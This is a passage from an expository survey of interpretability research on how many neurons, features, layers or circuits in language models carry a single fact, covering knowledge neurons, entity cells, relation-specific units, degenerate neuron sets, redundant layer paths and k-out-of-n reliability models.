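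Zeroing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of plural words such as "these" and "several" and raised that of most singular ones, but it rarely changed which sentence the model ranked higher. On the main test, the model ranked the grammatical form higher in 100% of pairs before the edit and 94.8% afterwards, and the drop was smaller on three related tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' measurements of how often editing the knowledge neurons produces the intended new answer. The rates on two datasets were 48% and 23% for T5-XL, but only 2% and 11% for GPT-J.

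Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence is that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered" before a singular noun ("scattered rioting"), but writers use it more often before plurals, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together as well as the grammatical rule. Whether to call this knowledge matters less for counting carriers, because a neuron can be a carrier without storing anything.

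The low rates do show that the few neurons this search finds are seldom a removal set. The rest of the support could come from many neurons that each score below the one-fifth cutoff, neurons that respond to only one phrasing, members of OR gates, or attention heads. A search that keeps only the largest single effects can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### One neuron per person or place

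A single neuron may be enough for a model to identify the subject of a question. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons, which they call entity cells, in seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 200 well-known subjects, including people, places, organisations and films, and looked for neurons that respond to a subject's name whatever the prompt asks about it. The paper's title refers to the "grandmother cell" in neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

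The prompts had forms such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, Yona and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the name and converted it to $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked all neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

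with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If two neurons both average $z = 10$ but one varies by 1 across the prompts and the other by 5, their scores are 100 and 20. The score rewards strong, steady activation and takes no account of the model's answer, so the top-ranked neuron is only a candidate until an intervention shows that it matters.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. For 198 of the 200 entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues multiplied each top-ranked neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. When they did this to Barack Obama's neuron, the recall score for Obama fell from 1 to 0.12 at the lowest setting, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the test of damaging recall about their own entity without disrupting the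 model.

Scaling the neuron by −3 makes it subtract three times what it normally adds, which is a change four times as large as zeroing it. If the damage to recall were proportional to the change, zeroing the neuron would do a quarter as much damage. The result shows that changing one neuron can stop the model from recalling facts about Obama, but it doesn't show that the model needs this neuron to recall them.

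The second experiment came closer to testing whether one neuron is sufficient. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal state at that position to an average over many entities. They then raised the activation of a single entity's neuron, such as Obama's. They used 109 questions for which the intact model, given the real name, ranked the right answer among its five most likely next tokens. With the right neuron active, the answer was in the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% with the average state alone and 1.8% with another entity's neuron.

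Adding more neurons hardly helped, as 41 of 79 entities passed with one and 42 with several. However, Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the result. The test is also a form of denoising, in which the rest of the network stays intact. The Obama neuron identifies the subject of the question for later layers, which still have to supply "Michelle". Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to more widely distributed factual circuits.

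Some neurons in their full list may also be responding to a word rather than an entity, because the method reads activations at the last token of a name. Troy and Helen of Troy share a top neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. However, most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its expanded form also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several scripts. These results would be hard to explain if the neurons only recognised strings of letters, but the checks covered just a few entities.

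The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B unsurprisingly had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. Models from other families gave weaker results. In the base Qwen model, 75 of the 131 neurons that passed the first test also passed an injection test that allowed up to five neurons per entity, compared with 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B, 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, and only 5 of 40 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In OLMo, suppressing the chosen neuron also affected recall about the control entity. Single neurons that give access to everything a model knows about someone may therefore be common in Qwen2.5 and rare in Llama.

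### Thousands of units per relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the largest counts in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, regardless of which company is named. Using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 12 relations, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated prompts about one relation from prompts about the others. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects hadn't appeared in the search. They counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens were right.

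Liu and colleagues define a neuron differently from the definition used so far. In Llama models, the activation of a hidden neuron is the product of two numbers, each from its own weight matrix. Liu and colleagues count each of these numbers as a neuron, along with every output of the third matrix, which writes the block's result to the residual stream. By this count the 7B model has 835,584 neurons, but it has only about 352,000 hidden neurons. Zeroing either of the two numbers switches off one hidden neuron, while zeroing an output of the third matrix removes what all the hidden neurons in the block add to one dimension of the stream.

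Zeroing 3,000 selected units, or 0.36% of the total in the 7B model, clearly lowered accuracy on most relations. Zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. But accuracy reached zero in only one case, the 13B model's recall of the country where a landmark stands.

Liu and colleagues then varied the number of zeroed units in the 7B model from 10 to 50,000. For most relations, accuracy dropped substantially only when the number reached 3,000 or 10,000. But zeroing 50 units was enough to reduce accuracy from 80% to 50% for the constellation a star belongs to, and accuracy declined similarly for the instrument a musician plays. The most robust relation was a person's occupation, which still had about 20% accuracy with 50,000 units zeroed, roughly 6% of the total. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. Each curve averages over 50 facts,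 so it can't show how abruptly any one of them fails.

The facts that survived the loss of 3,000 units also tended to be more common in text. Liu and colleagues estimated how common they were from Dolma, an open collection of training text, because Llama 2's training data isn't public. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model ($p = 0.03$) but not for the 7B model ($p = 0.11$). A fact that appears more often in training may have a larger margin, more carriers or both, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

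To test whether the 3,000 units act together or the last 2,000 cause the errors alone, Liu and colleagues collected the prompts that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 units zeroed but not with all 3,000. There were 103 across the 12 relations. They then restored the first 1,000 units and zeroed only the other 2,000. The model still answered 25 of the prompts wrong, so the other 78 failed only when both groups were zeroed. In five relations, including star constellations, all 36 affected answers were correct again. Exceptions included the position that an athlete plays, with 11 of 20 answers still wrong, and a person's mother, with five of seven.

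Most of these failures, then, required the loss of both groups. Liu and colleagues call this a cumulative effect, and this effect doesn't require the groups to interact. In the earlier example, the contributions of the three equal neurons simply added, and the answer survived the loss of any one neuron but not of any two. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the groups interact.

Removing 3,000 neurons was enough to cause errors, but this doesn't show that a relation needs that many. The ranking selects neurons that respond to the relation, and some of them may contribute nothing to the answer. Removing neurons in order of their effect on the margin might cause the same errors with far fewer removals.

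Zeroing longer lists has the opposite problem, because it harms unrelated recall. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed roughly stable until the list reached 3,000 or 10,000 units and then began to fall. In the worst case, zeroing the 50,000 units that ranked highest for company headquarters reduced accuracy on every relation to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues think some of those units support text generation in general. If so, the model's failure to name a headquarters is weak evidence of where it stores that information.

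Even the shorter lists overlapped between relations. The top 3,000 units for "father" and the top 3,000 for "mother" had 2,053 in common, though these two relations also shared many subjects. Removing the units for any one of five other relations made the 7B model better at naming people's mothers.

### The final layer of GPT-2

A neuron with a high attribution score may not carry the fact at all. In the *Darkness Visible* experiment mentioned earlier, zeroing the neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' method usually made the right answer more likely, and the average gain was 8 percentage points. The experiment covered the last of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. The same eight neurons each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring ones for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If each neuron held a particular fact,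 the highest-scoring neurons should have differed from prompt to prompt. According to the study, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so zeroing them makes those words less likely and leaves more probability for the right answer.

The larger experiment tested whether the layer's other neurons, about 3,040 of them, could together produce the answer. For each of 160 factual prompts, it added up their contributions one by one, from largest to smallest, and checked how high the correct token ranked in the total. The token reached the top ten for 18 prompts, or 11%, and its median rank was about 1,900. The method worked best when the wording left few options, as in "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The study concludes from this that the layer strengthens or weakens what attention has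 already brought in, and does not retrieve facts itself. For instance, the model already favoured "moon" as the next word of "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" before the last MLP block ran.

This conclusion depends on a demanding test, because a block can help the model predict "Paris" without ranking it first in the block's own output. Suppose the block adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", nothing to "Lyon", and 2 to each of 6,000 words with far lower logits. "Paris" then ranks no higher than 6,001st in the block's output, yet its margin over "Lyon" has grown by 1. The prompts are also a poor sample of what the model can recall, since the intact GPT-2 Small ranked "Paris" only fifth and "Moscow" seventh on their prompts. But it did rank "whale" first after "blue", even though the layer's own output ranked that word 26,557th.

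According to the study, MLP blocks in middle layers may well promote correct answers, and whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts remains open. Its result is therefore compatible with larger neuron counts elsewhere, but it makes the BERT method less trustworthy for finding the neurons that carry a fact.

### Is a neuron the right thing to count?

A fact may depend on a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Many researchers have assumed that this is how language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition. One tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary.

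Counting features instead of neurons can greatly change the count. Suppose "Dublin" has a margin of 2, and one feature, spread evenly over 300 neurons, contributes 3 to that margin. Removing the feature flips the answer, but removing its neurons one at a time flips it only after more than 200 are gone. "One feature" and "300 neurons" are equally correct descriptions of the same carrier. Feature counts are also partly arbitrary, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size.

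In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are better units than most of the field believes. He claims that the apparently unrelated things that activate a neuron usually have something in common. In one example, a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". Other neurons start by responding to one pattern and come to respond to related ones. For example, a detector for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces long extracts from the essay.

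The essay backs this up with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts his estimate for an older model, GPT-2 XL, at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

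The increase from 1.7% isn't a like-for-like comparison, as Mowshowitz points out. The old figure seems to come from a strict test. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and that only 5,203 of them (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation. Having one main meaning is a looser requirement, since a neuron could meet it even if most of its variance came from weak responses to other things.

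Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose and several of its examples still looked like mixtures. Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, especially in combination with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is due to follow.

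The weak responses are the part of this dispute that matters for counting carriers, because a neuron's main function describes only what activates it most, while ablation removes everything it does on a given prompt. If the margin for "Dublin" comes from hundreds of small contributions by neurons that mainly respond to other things, an accurate label for each neuron wouldn't reveal that. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons. If he is right, neuron counts and feature counts should get closer as models grow, but the published figures don't yet show how many narrow neurons one fact would need.

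### Entities, relations and single facts

Some of the disagreement arises because the counts are of different things. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to use both the entity, France, and the relation, "capital of". Suppose that one neuron identifies France, 500 neurons identify the relation, and a later part of the network needs both. Suppressing the France neuron would stop the model from recalling France's capital, currency and president. Suppressing the 500 would stop it from recalling Paris and every other capital. Each group is a removal set for the fact about Paris, but neither group's size is the number of neurons that carry the fact. The same model could therefore have one neuron per entity and thousands of units per relation.

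The neurons' locations fit this picture. The entity neurons in Qwen2.5 are mostly in early layers, at the entity's name, while the relation units in Llama-2 are mostly in the middle layers. Nobody has checked it directly, since the two studies used different models. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found for single facts may also not be specific to those facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or 30% of the typical set of 4.13, whereas two facts with different relations shared only 0.09, so some of these neurons may respond to the relation. Dai and colleagues give no corresponding figure for two facts about the same entity, so it is unclear how many neurons are specific to one fact.

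The threshold also depends on the model, the relation and the measure of success. The same search for entity neurons gave much stronger results in Qwen2.5 than in Llama-3.1. With one search method for relation units, ablating 50 was enough to seriously damage recall for one relation, while ablating 50,000 did not eliminate it for another. Even for one fact in one model, the threshold would differ depending on whether the measure was a 29% fall in probability, a right answer among the top five, or two correct tokens.

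It can be hard to tell whether two prompts test the same fact. Niu and colleagues tested ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of an MLP block, on statements about capitals. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, for example, a consistent model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the edits changed the original statement in 96% to 100% of cases but carried over to the reversed one in only 24% to 34%. The two directions probably rely on at least some different weights, so a count based on one direction may miss neurons needed for the other.

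## Can separate sets of neurons each hold the same fact?

Two models may each have twelve neurons that support the answer "Paris" but differ in which of those neurons can be removed without losing the answer. In one model, the neurons may form separate groups that can each produce the answer alone. In the other, all twelve may contribute a little, so the answer depends only on how many are left. These arrangements are easy to confuse because some ablations have the same result in both models.

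### Copies, shared work and degeneracy

Suppose neurons A1 and A2 together are enough for the model to answer "Paris", B1 and B2 together are also enough, and neither pair does anything else. Each pair is then a spare copy of the other. An engineer could permanently delete either pair, and the model would lose only its protection against losing the other.

Now suppose that twelve neurons each add 1 to the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon", while the rest of the network subtracts 5. The intact margin is 7, any six survivors leave a margin of 1, and five leave a tie. All twelve contribute equally, and no particular group holds the fact. Yet there are 462 ways to split the twelve into halves, and in every case either half is enough to produce "Paris". Two separate sufficient sets are therefore not evidence that the network holds two copies of the fact. A better test is to remove one neuron from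 each set. If every member of a set is essential to it, as in the first example, both sets stop working and the answer changes. If the contributions simply add up, as they do here, the ten remaining neurons leave a margin of 5 and the answer is still "Paris".

The third arrangement is degeneracy, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function but also have functions of their own. Either pair, A or B, is again enough for the model to answer "Paris", but A also helps it name the yen as Japan's currency, and B helps it name the author of *Hamlet*. Deleting A leaves "Paris" intact but damages the answer about the yen. To demonstrate degeneracy, an experimenter has to show that the model can recall one fact with either set deleted, as long as the other remains, and that each set also matters for some other fact.

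### From pairs to sets

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, applied the term to language models. In their illustration, an attribution search finds ten knowledge neurons for a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 barely lowers the completion probability, and neither does suppressing 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five lowers it substantially. They define a group $d$ of knowledge neurons as degenerate if

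$$P(N) - P(N\setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \ \text{ for every proper subset } S \subsetneq d, \qquad P(N) - P(N\setminus d) > T_{\text{high}}$$

where $N$ is the full list of knowledge neurons for the fact, $P(X)$ is the completion probability when the neurons in $X$ are active, and the two $T$s are thresholds that the researchers choose.

The number of subsets doubles with every neuron on the list, so Chen, Cao and colleagues searched only for pairs. They first kept the neurons that had little effect when removed alone, then looked for pairs of these that had a large effect when removed together. This search can't recover the sets in their example. If neurons 1 and 2 work only together, and so do 3, 4 and 5, the search returns six pairs, each with one neuron from each set, and nothing in the result shows that 1 and 2 belong together.

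Two neurons can also pass the test without covering for each other. If the margin is 6 and each neuron adds 3.5 to it whether or not the other is intact, losing one lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.92, and losing both lowers it to 0.27.

The first experiments used multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, with queries in English and Chinese. The pairs might have arisen because a multilingual model stores a fact once per language, so Chen, Cao and colleagues repeated the search in the ordinary BERT and GPT-2. They found pairs there too.

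The definition changed in the version published at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, let the sets have any size. A fact now has a collection $D = \{B_1, \dots, B_s\}$ of sets, which must satisfy

$$P(D) \approx P(B_i) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\varnothing) \ll P(B_i) \quad\text{for every } i$$

The formulas mean that any one set should support the answer about as well as all of them together, and that the model should fail when every set is inactive. Chen, Cao and colleagues add that the sets should help store other facts, which distinguishes degeneracy from plain redundancy, but the formulas don't include this condition.

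### Building the sets from the weights

The newer method first lists the knowledge neurons for each fact. It scores each neuron with a variant of integrated gradients that compares the neuron's activation on the query with its activation when an end-of-text marker replaces one of the words. It then adds up each neuron's scores over the words and keeps the neurons above a cutoff.

The next step assigns a distance to each pair of neurons on the list. For neurons A and B in neighbouring layers, the distance is

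$$d_{AB} = \left|\frac{1}{w_{AB}}\right|$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the weight that connects them, so a strong connection means a short distance. If the neurons are further apart, the method adds up the distances along the shortest route through other knowledge neurons. A weight of 0.5 from A to B and one of 0.25 from B to C give distances of 2 and 4, so A and C are 6 apart. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, because neither feeds the other, and can end up in one set only through neurons in other layers.

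These distances simplify how a transformer works. Its MLP neurons read from and write to the residual stream, so no single stored weight links two of them, and a neuron can influence a distant layer without any knowledge neuron in between. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including that their distance ignores the sign of a weight, so a neuron that strongly suppresses another counts as its close neighbour.

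The third step, clustering, raises a distance limit $R$ from zero and joins neurons as soon as the limit exceeds the distance between them. Suppose that A and B join at $R = 2$, C joins them at 3, and D joins at 9. The cluster of A and B lasts for 1 unit before it grows, while the cluster of A, B and C lasts for 6. The method keeps clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lived one, on the assumption that tightly connected neurons store a fact together.

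Finally, a cluster counts as one of the fact's sets if the completion probability is at least 0.3 when that cluster is active. The earlier steps depend on the scores and the weights, so this is the first check of whether a whole set supports the answer.

### Suppressing one set, then all of them

Chen, Cao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b on TempLama, a dataset of dated facts such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. They suppressed more and more of a fact's neuron sets and measured the relative fall in completion probability. In the ACL version of the paper, the probability fell by less than 20% as long as one set was left intact, and by roughly 40% to 60% once all were suppressed. A 2024 preprint of *Cracking Factual Knowledge* gives average falls for GPT-2 of 9.3% when some of the sets were suppressed and 55.6% when all were. For facts with two sets, the fall was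 7.9% with one suppressed and 53% with both.

The same preprint tests the pairs from the older method for comparison. In GPT-2, suppressing all of them lowered the probability by only 0.9%, so they were not important for these facts.

The results for LLaMA2-7b seem weaker. For facts with two sets, the ACL version reports that losing both causes a fall 45 percentage points larger than losing one in GPT-2, but only 13 points larger in LLaMA2-7b. If losing one set causes a fall of less than 20%, losing both can cause a fall of at most about 33%, which is below the range given for the method as a whole. For facts with more sets, the ACL version instead reports the final jump divided by the standard deviation of the earlier falls. This gives flat plateaus a high score, but the score can become very large when the earlier falls happen to be similar, and with three sets the standard deviation comes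 from just two numbers.

A sudden fall in probability also doesn't prove that the sets compensate for each other. Suppose a fact starts at 0.99 and follows the GPT-2 averages for two sets. Its probability falls to 0.91 and then to 0.47, so removing the first set lowers it by 2.3 logits and removing the second by 2.5. Two sets that contribute independently would produce the same pattern. If the fact starts at 0.60, its probability falls to 0.55 and then to 0.28. These drops are 0.2 and 1.1 logits, a strong sign that each set makes up for the loss of the other. GPT-2 is probably not 99% sure of many such facts, since the smallest version ranked "Paris" only fifth on the prompt described earlier. Some compensation therefore seems likely, but the average percentages can't confirm it without the starting probabilities or, better still, the margins.

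### Enough on its own, or just tolerated?

Suppressing all sets but one leaves the rest of the network in place, including the attention heads, the neurons below the attribution cutoff, and the knowledge neurons whose clusters were rejected. The experiment therefore shows that the model tolerates the loss of the other sets, but not that the remaining set is sufficient on its own. Other parts of the network clearly carry the fact too, because the model kept around half of its original completion probability even with every set suppressed. An answer that started at 0.90 would end up between 0.36 and 0.54, and might well remain the model's first choice.

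This remaining support also weakens the final filter. Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the intact model and 0.45 with every set suppressed. A cluster that contributes nothing to the answer would still pass the test, because the probability with only that cluster active would be 0.45, above the required 0.3. Comparing each cluster with the fully suppressed model would avoid this problem.

The starting list may also leave out relevant neurons. Attribution scores miss the members of OR gates, so the list would omit sets that can fully replace each other. The method is therefore more likely to find partial backups than perfect ones, and a fact may have more sets than the method finds.

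There is less evidence that the sets also store other facts. An illustration in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* shows one set also storing the capital of China and another the capital of the United States, but the suppression experiments measured only the fact for which the sets had been found. A direct test would suppress one set, confirm that the model still gives the original answer, and check whether it fails to recall other facts.

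There is some indirect evidence that the same neurons can help to store more than one answer. When Chen, Cao and colleagues trained the models on new facts, over 80% of the degenerate neurons were among those whose weights changed most, compared with 61% of all knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and 52% in LLaMA2-7b. But the new facts had the same subjects and relations as the old ones, with a later date and a deliberately wrong answer, so the overlap doesn't show that a set of neurons for an athlete's team also helps to store an unrelated fact.

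Chen, Cao and colleagues also tested whether the sets protect recall from errors in the query. They replaced, inserted or deleted part of the query at random. In the intact models, this lowered the probability of the correct answer only slightly. With the degenerate neurons suppressed, the probability was roughly 30% to 50% lower for the damaged query than for the clean one. The result is consistent with extra carriers protecting recall from noise, but separate sets aren't needed to explain it, because anything that lowers the margin will make a model more sensitive to further damage.

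### Different routes through the layers

A study of whole layers comes closer to showing that separate parts of a network can each do the same work. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how models build up information about the subject of a question, such as Angela Merkel in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". They followed the residual stream at the position of the name to find which layers had to process it.

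First they found the layer by which the model had finished processing the name. They copied the residual stream's state after one layer into all the later layers at the name's position, so those layers could no longer change it. They took the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" as the end of the path.

Then they searched for layers before that point that the model could do without. To skip some layers, they passed the output of one layer directly to a much later one. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". If the model still output "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. Starting from the name's initial vector, they made the longest jump that preserved the answer, then the longest one from there, and so on. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 failed, a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next one reached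 layer 8.

To find a second path, Hochman and colleagues ran the same search without the limit on where it had to end. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), all of which the model already completed correctly with a single token. The search found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average per path | LLaMA, first path | LLaMA, second path | Qwen, first path | Qwen, second path |
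|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, counting the initial vector | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Last layer of the path | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

The search returns at most two paths per fact, but some facts have more. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of the first path to the end of the second. For 35.4% of the facts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, this produced at least one new path that worked. The average number of working combinations was 2.75 in LLaMA and 4.13 in Qwen. They describe their results as a lower bound, because a search that always takes the longest jump misses other paths.

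Paths can skip layers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A layer may add information about Merkel's career that is irrelevant to her mother tongue, or something useful that other layers also supply. Skipping was common even in the first paths, which left out at least one layer for 33.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. A skipped layer may still contribute in a normal run, because the search favors long jumps and leaves out every layer it can without losing the answer.

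Where the second paths end also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's own earlier state instead of activations for Bill Gates, the number of layers needed hardly changed, but the second paths ended about four layers later in LLaMA and three in Qwen. The researchers suspect that the conflicting information about Gates forces the model to determine the answer earlier.

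This is stronger evidence of sufficiency than the neuron experiments provide, because a path has to work while the skipped layers process the wrong person. But it shows sufficiency at only one position in the prompt, since all the layers remain available at the words "mother tongue" and at the final word, where the model produces its answer. The two paths must differ but may share layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so the result doesn't show how many of them a path needs. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model uses the second path in a normal run or the path is a leftover from training.

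### Many circuits for one task

Experimenters can also search for alternatives by penalising overlap with what they have already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for connections in GPT-2, each of which carries the output of one attention head or MLP block to another. They used the Mary and John task, in which the model has to favour the name that appears only once. The answer is in the prompt, so the task doesn't test whether the model recalls a fact.

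The researchers used an optimiser to learn which connections to keep, with the values passing through all the others set to zero. Once it had found one working circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share. The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three connections, but none of the three was essential, since the optimiser could find another good circuit when any one of them was removed.

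Each of these circuits is sufficient on its own, but they don't back each other up. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name just 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The shared connections may matter a great deal, or the rest of the network may push the model towards the wrong name once the first circuit is gone. The optimisation also favoured connections whose removal would ruin the model's performance. A circuit that produces the right answer on its own may therefore fail to do so when the rest of the network is active.

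Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the circuits coexist in normal operation and differ from backup components, which become important only after damage. They reason that the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that a single sparse one is unlikely to be the only one that works. This is a convincing reason not to call any one circuit *the* mechanism, but it is less clear that the intact model uses all 20. An optimiser choosing among more than 30,000 connections may find combinations that separate two names in ways that matter little when the model runs normally.

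### When the neurons change with the wording

Researchers can also find different circuits for the same task when they use different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on the two-names task in which the circuits formed families by sentence template. Similarly, several sets of neurons that seem to hold the same fact may instead correspond to different ways of asking about it.

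Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Localization* (ICLR 2025). They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then calculated a consistency score, the share of the neurons found that appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings give neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the score is 1/8. With a fixed cutoff, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b were inconsistent under all three search methods. Even the facts that passed in LLaMA3-8b had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

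Low scores could mean that the search is unreliable. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little to a fact, slight changes in their activations could make different ones rank highest for each wording.

An erasure experiment gives better evidence. Chen, Cao and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero and measured how well this erased the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the score was 0.34 on the same wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, it was 0.28 on the same wording and 0.30 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the score on the other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. The neurons therefore seem to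 matter more for some wordings than for others, although the low score of 0.34 suggests that the search misses much of what supports the answer, even for the wording it used.

Attention may determine which neurons take part in recall. When Chen, Cao and colleagues weakened the strongest attention scores on a query, the activations of that query's knowledge neurons fell, while those of neurons found for other wordings hardly changed. They conclude that knowledge neurons are often specific to a query rather than to a fact.

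A search may find different sets of neurons for different wordings of the same fact, such as set A for "The capital of China is" and set B for "China's capital is". These sets are not necessarily backups for each other. Removing one set at a time shows whether the model needs each set for its own wording or can recall the fact from either set.

| Removed | Answers if A and B back each other up | Answers if each set serves one wording |
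|---|---|---|
| A | Both right | First wrong, second right |
| B | Both right | First right, second wrong |
| A and B | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Averaging accuracy over wordings can make backup sets hard to distinguish from sets that each serve a different wording. If set A serves one wording and set B serves another, average accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when A is removed and to zero when B is also removed. The fact seems to lose its support in stages, even though neither wording had a backup set. The erasure scores for inconsistent facts resemble this pattern, while the plateaus in the suppression experiments resemble backup, because those experiments tested each fact on the query used to find its sets. The same model can show both patterns if several sets support a fact on one wording and a partly different collection of sets supports it on another.

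## How many carriers must survive?

When carriers contribute unequally, the number that must survive can depend on which ones survive. In the earlier example with twelve carriers, three large ones add 2.5 each to the margin, nine small ones add 0.5 each, and the rest of the network subtracts 6. The three large carriers are enough to preserve the answer on their own, but the nine small ones are not.

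The number of carriers that must survive therefore depends on how the survivors are chosen. With the best choice, three are enough to preserve the answer. With the worst choice, nine are not enough, but ten are, because any ten include a large carrier. Six chosen at random preserve the answer half the time. A published threshold means little unless the selection method is reported with it.

### Systems that need k of n parts

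Engineers ask the same question about machines with spare parts. Their basic model is the k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $n$ components work. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) gives the two extremes. A series system needs every component ($k = n$), like the AND gate described earlier, and a parallel system needs only one ($k = 1$), like the OR gate. If twelve carriers each add 1 to the margin and the rest of the network subtracts 5, the carriers form a 6-out-of-12 system, because at least six must survive to keep the margin positive.

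Carriers of different sizes need the weighted form of the model. Each component has a weight $w_i$, and the system works when the weights of the surviving set $S$ add up to more than a threshold $t$:

$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i > t$$

For a fact, the weights are the carriers' contributions to the margin, and $t$ is the amount the rest of the network subtracts from it. This is the additive margin model again, so it assumes that removing one carrier does not change what the others contribute.

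If each component of an unweighted system survives with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the system still works is

$$R = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Suppose a model can recall a fact only if at least seven of the fact's 12 carriers survive. The model then recalls the fact 99.95% of the time if each carrier has a 90% chance of surviving, and 16% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

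Carriers aren't always lost independently, though. Removing a whole layer removes every carrier in it. If all 12 sat in one layer, the model would keep the answer 90% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Losing carriers together would hurt recall when most carriers survive and help it when most don't. Torrado derives an exact formula for the effect of such dependence, which varies with $k$ and the pattern of dependence. Removing random neurons and random layers can therefore give different thresholds for the same fact.

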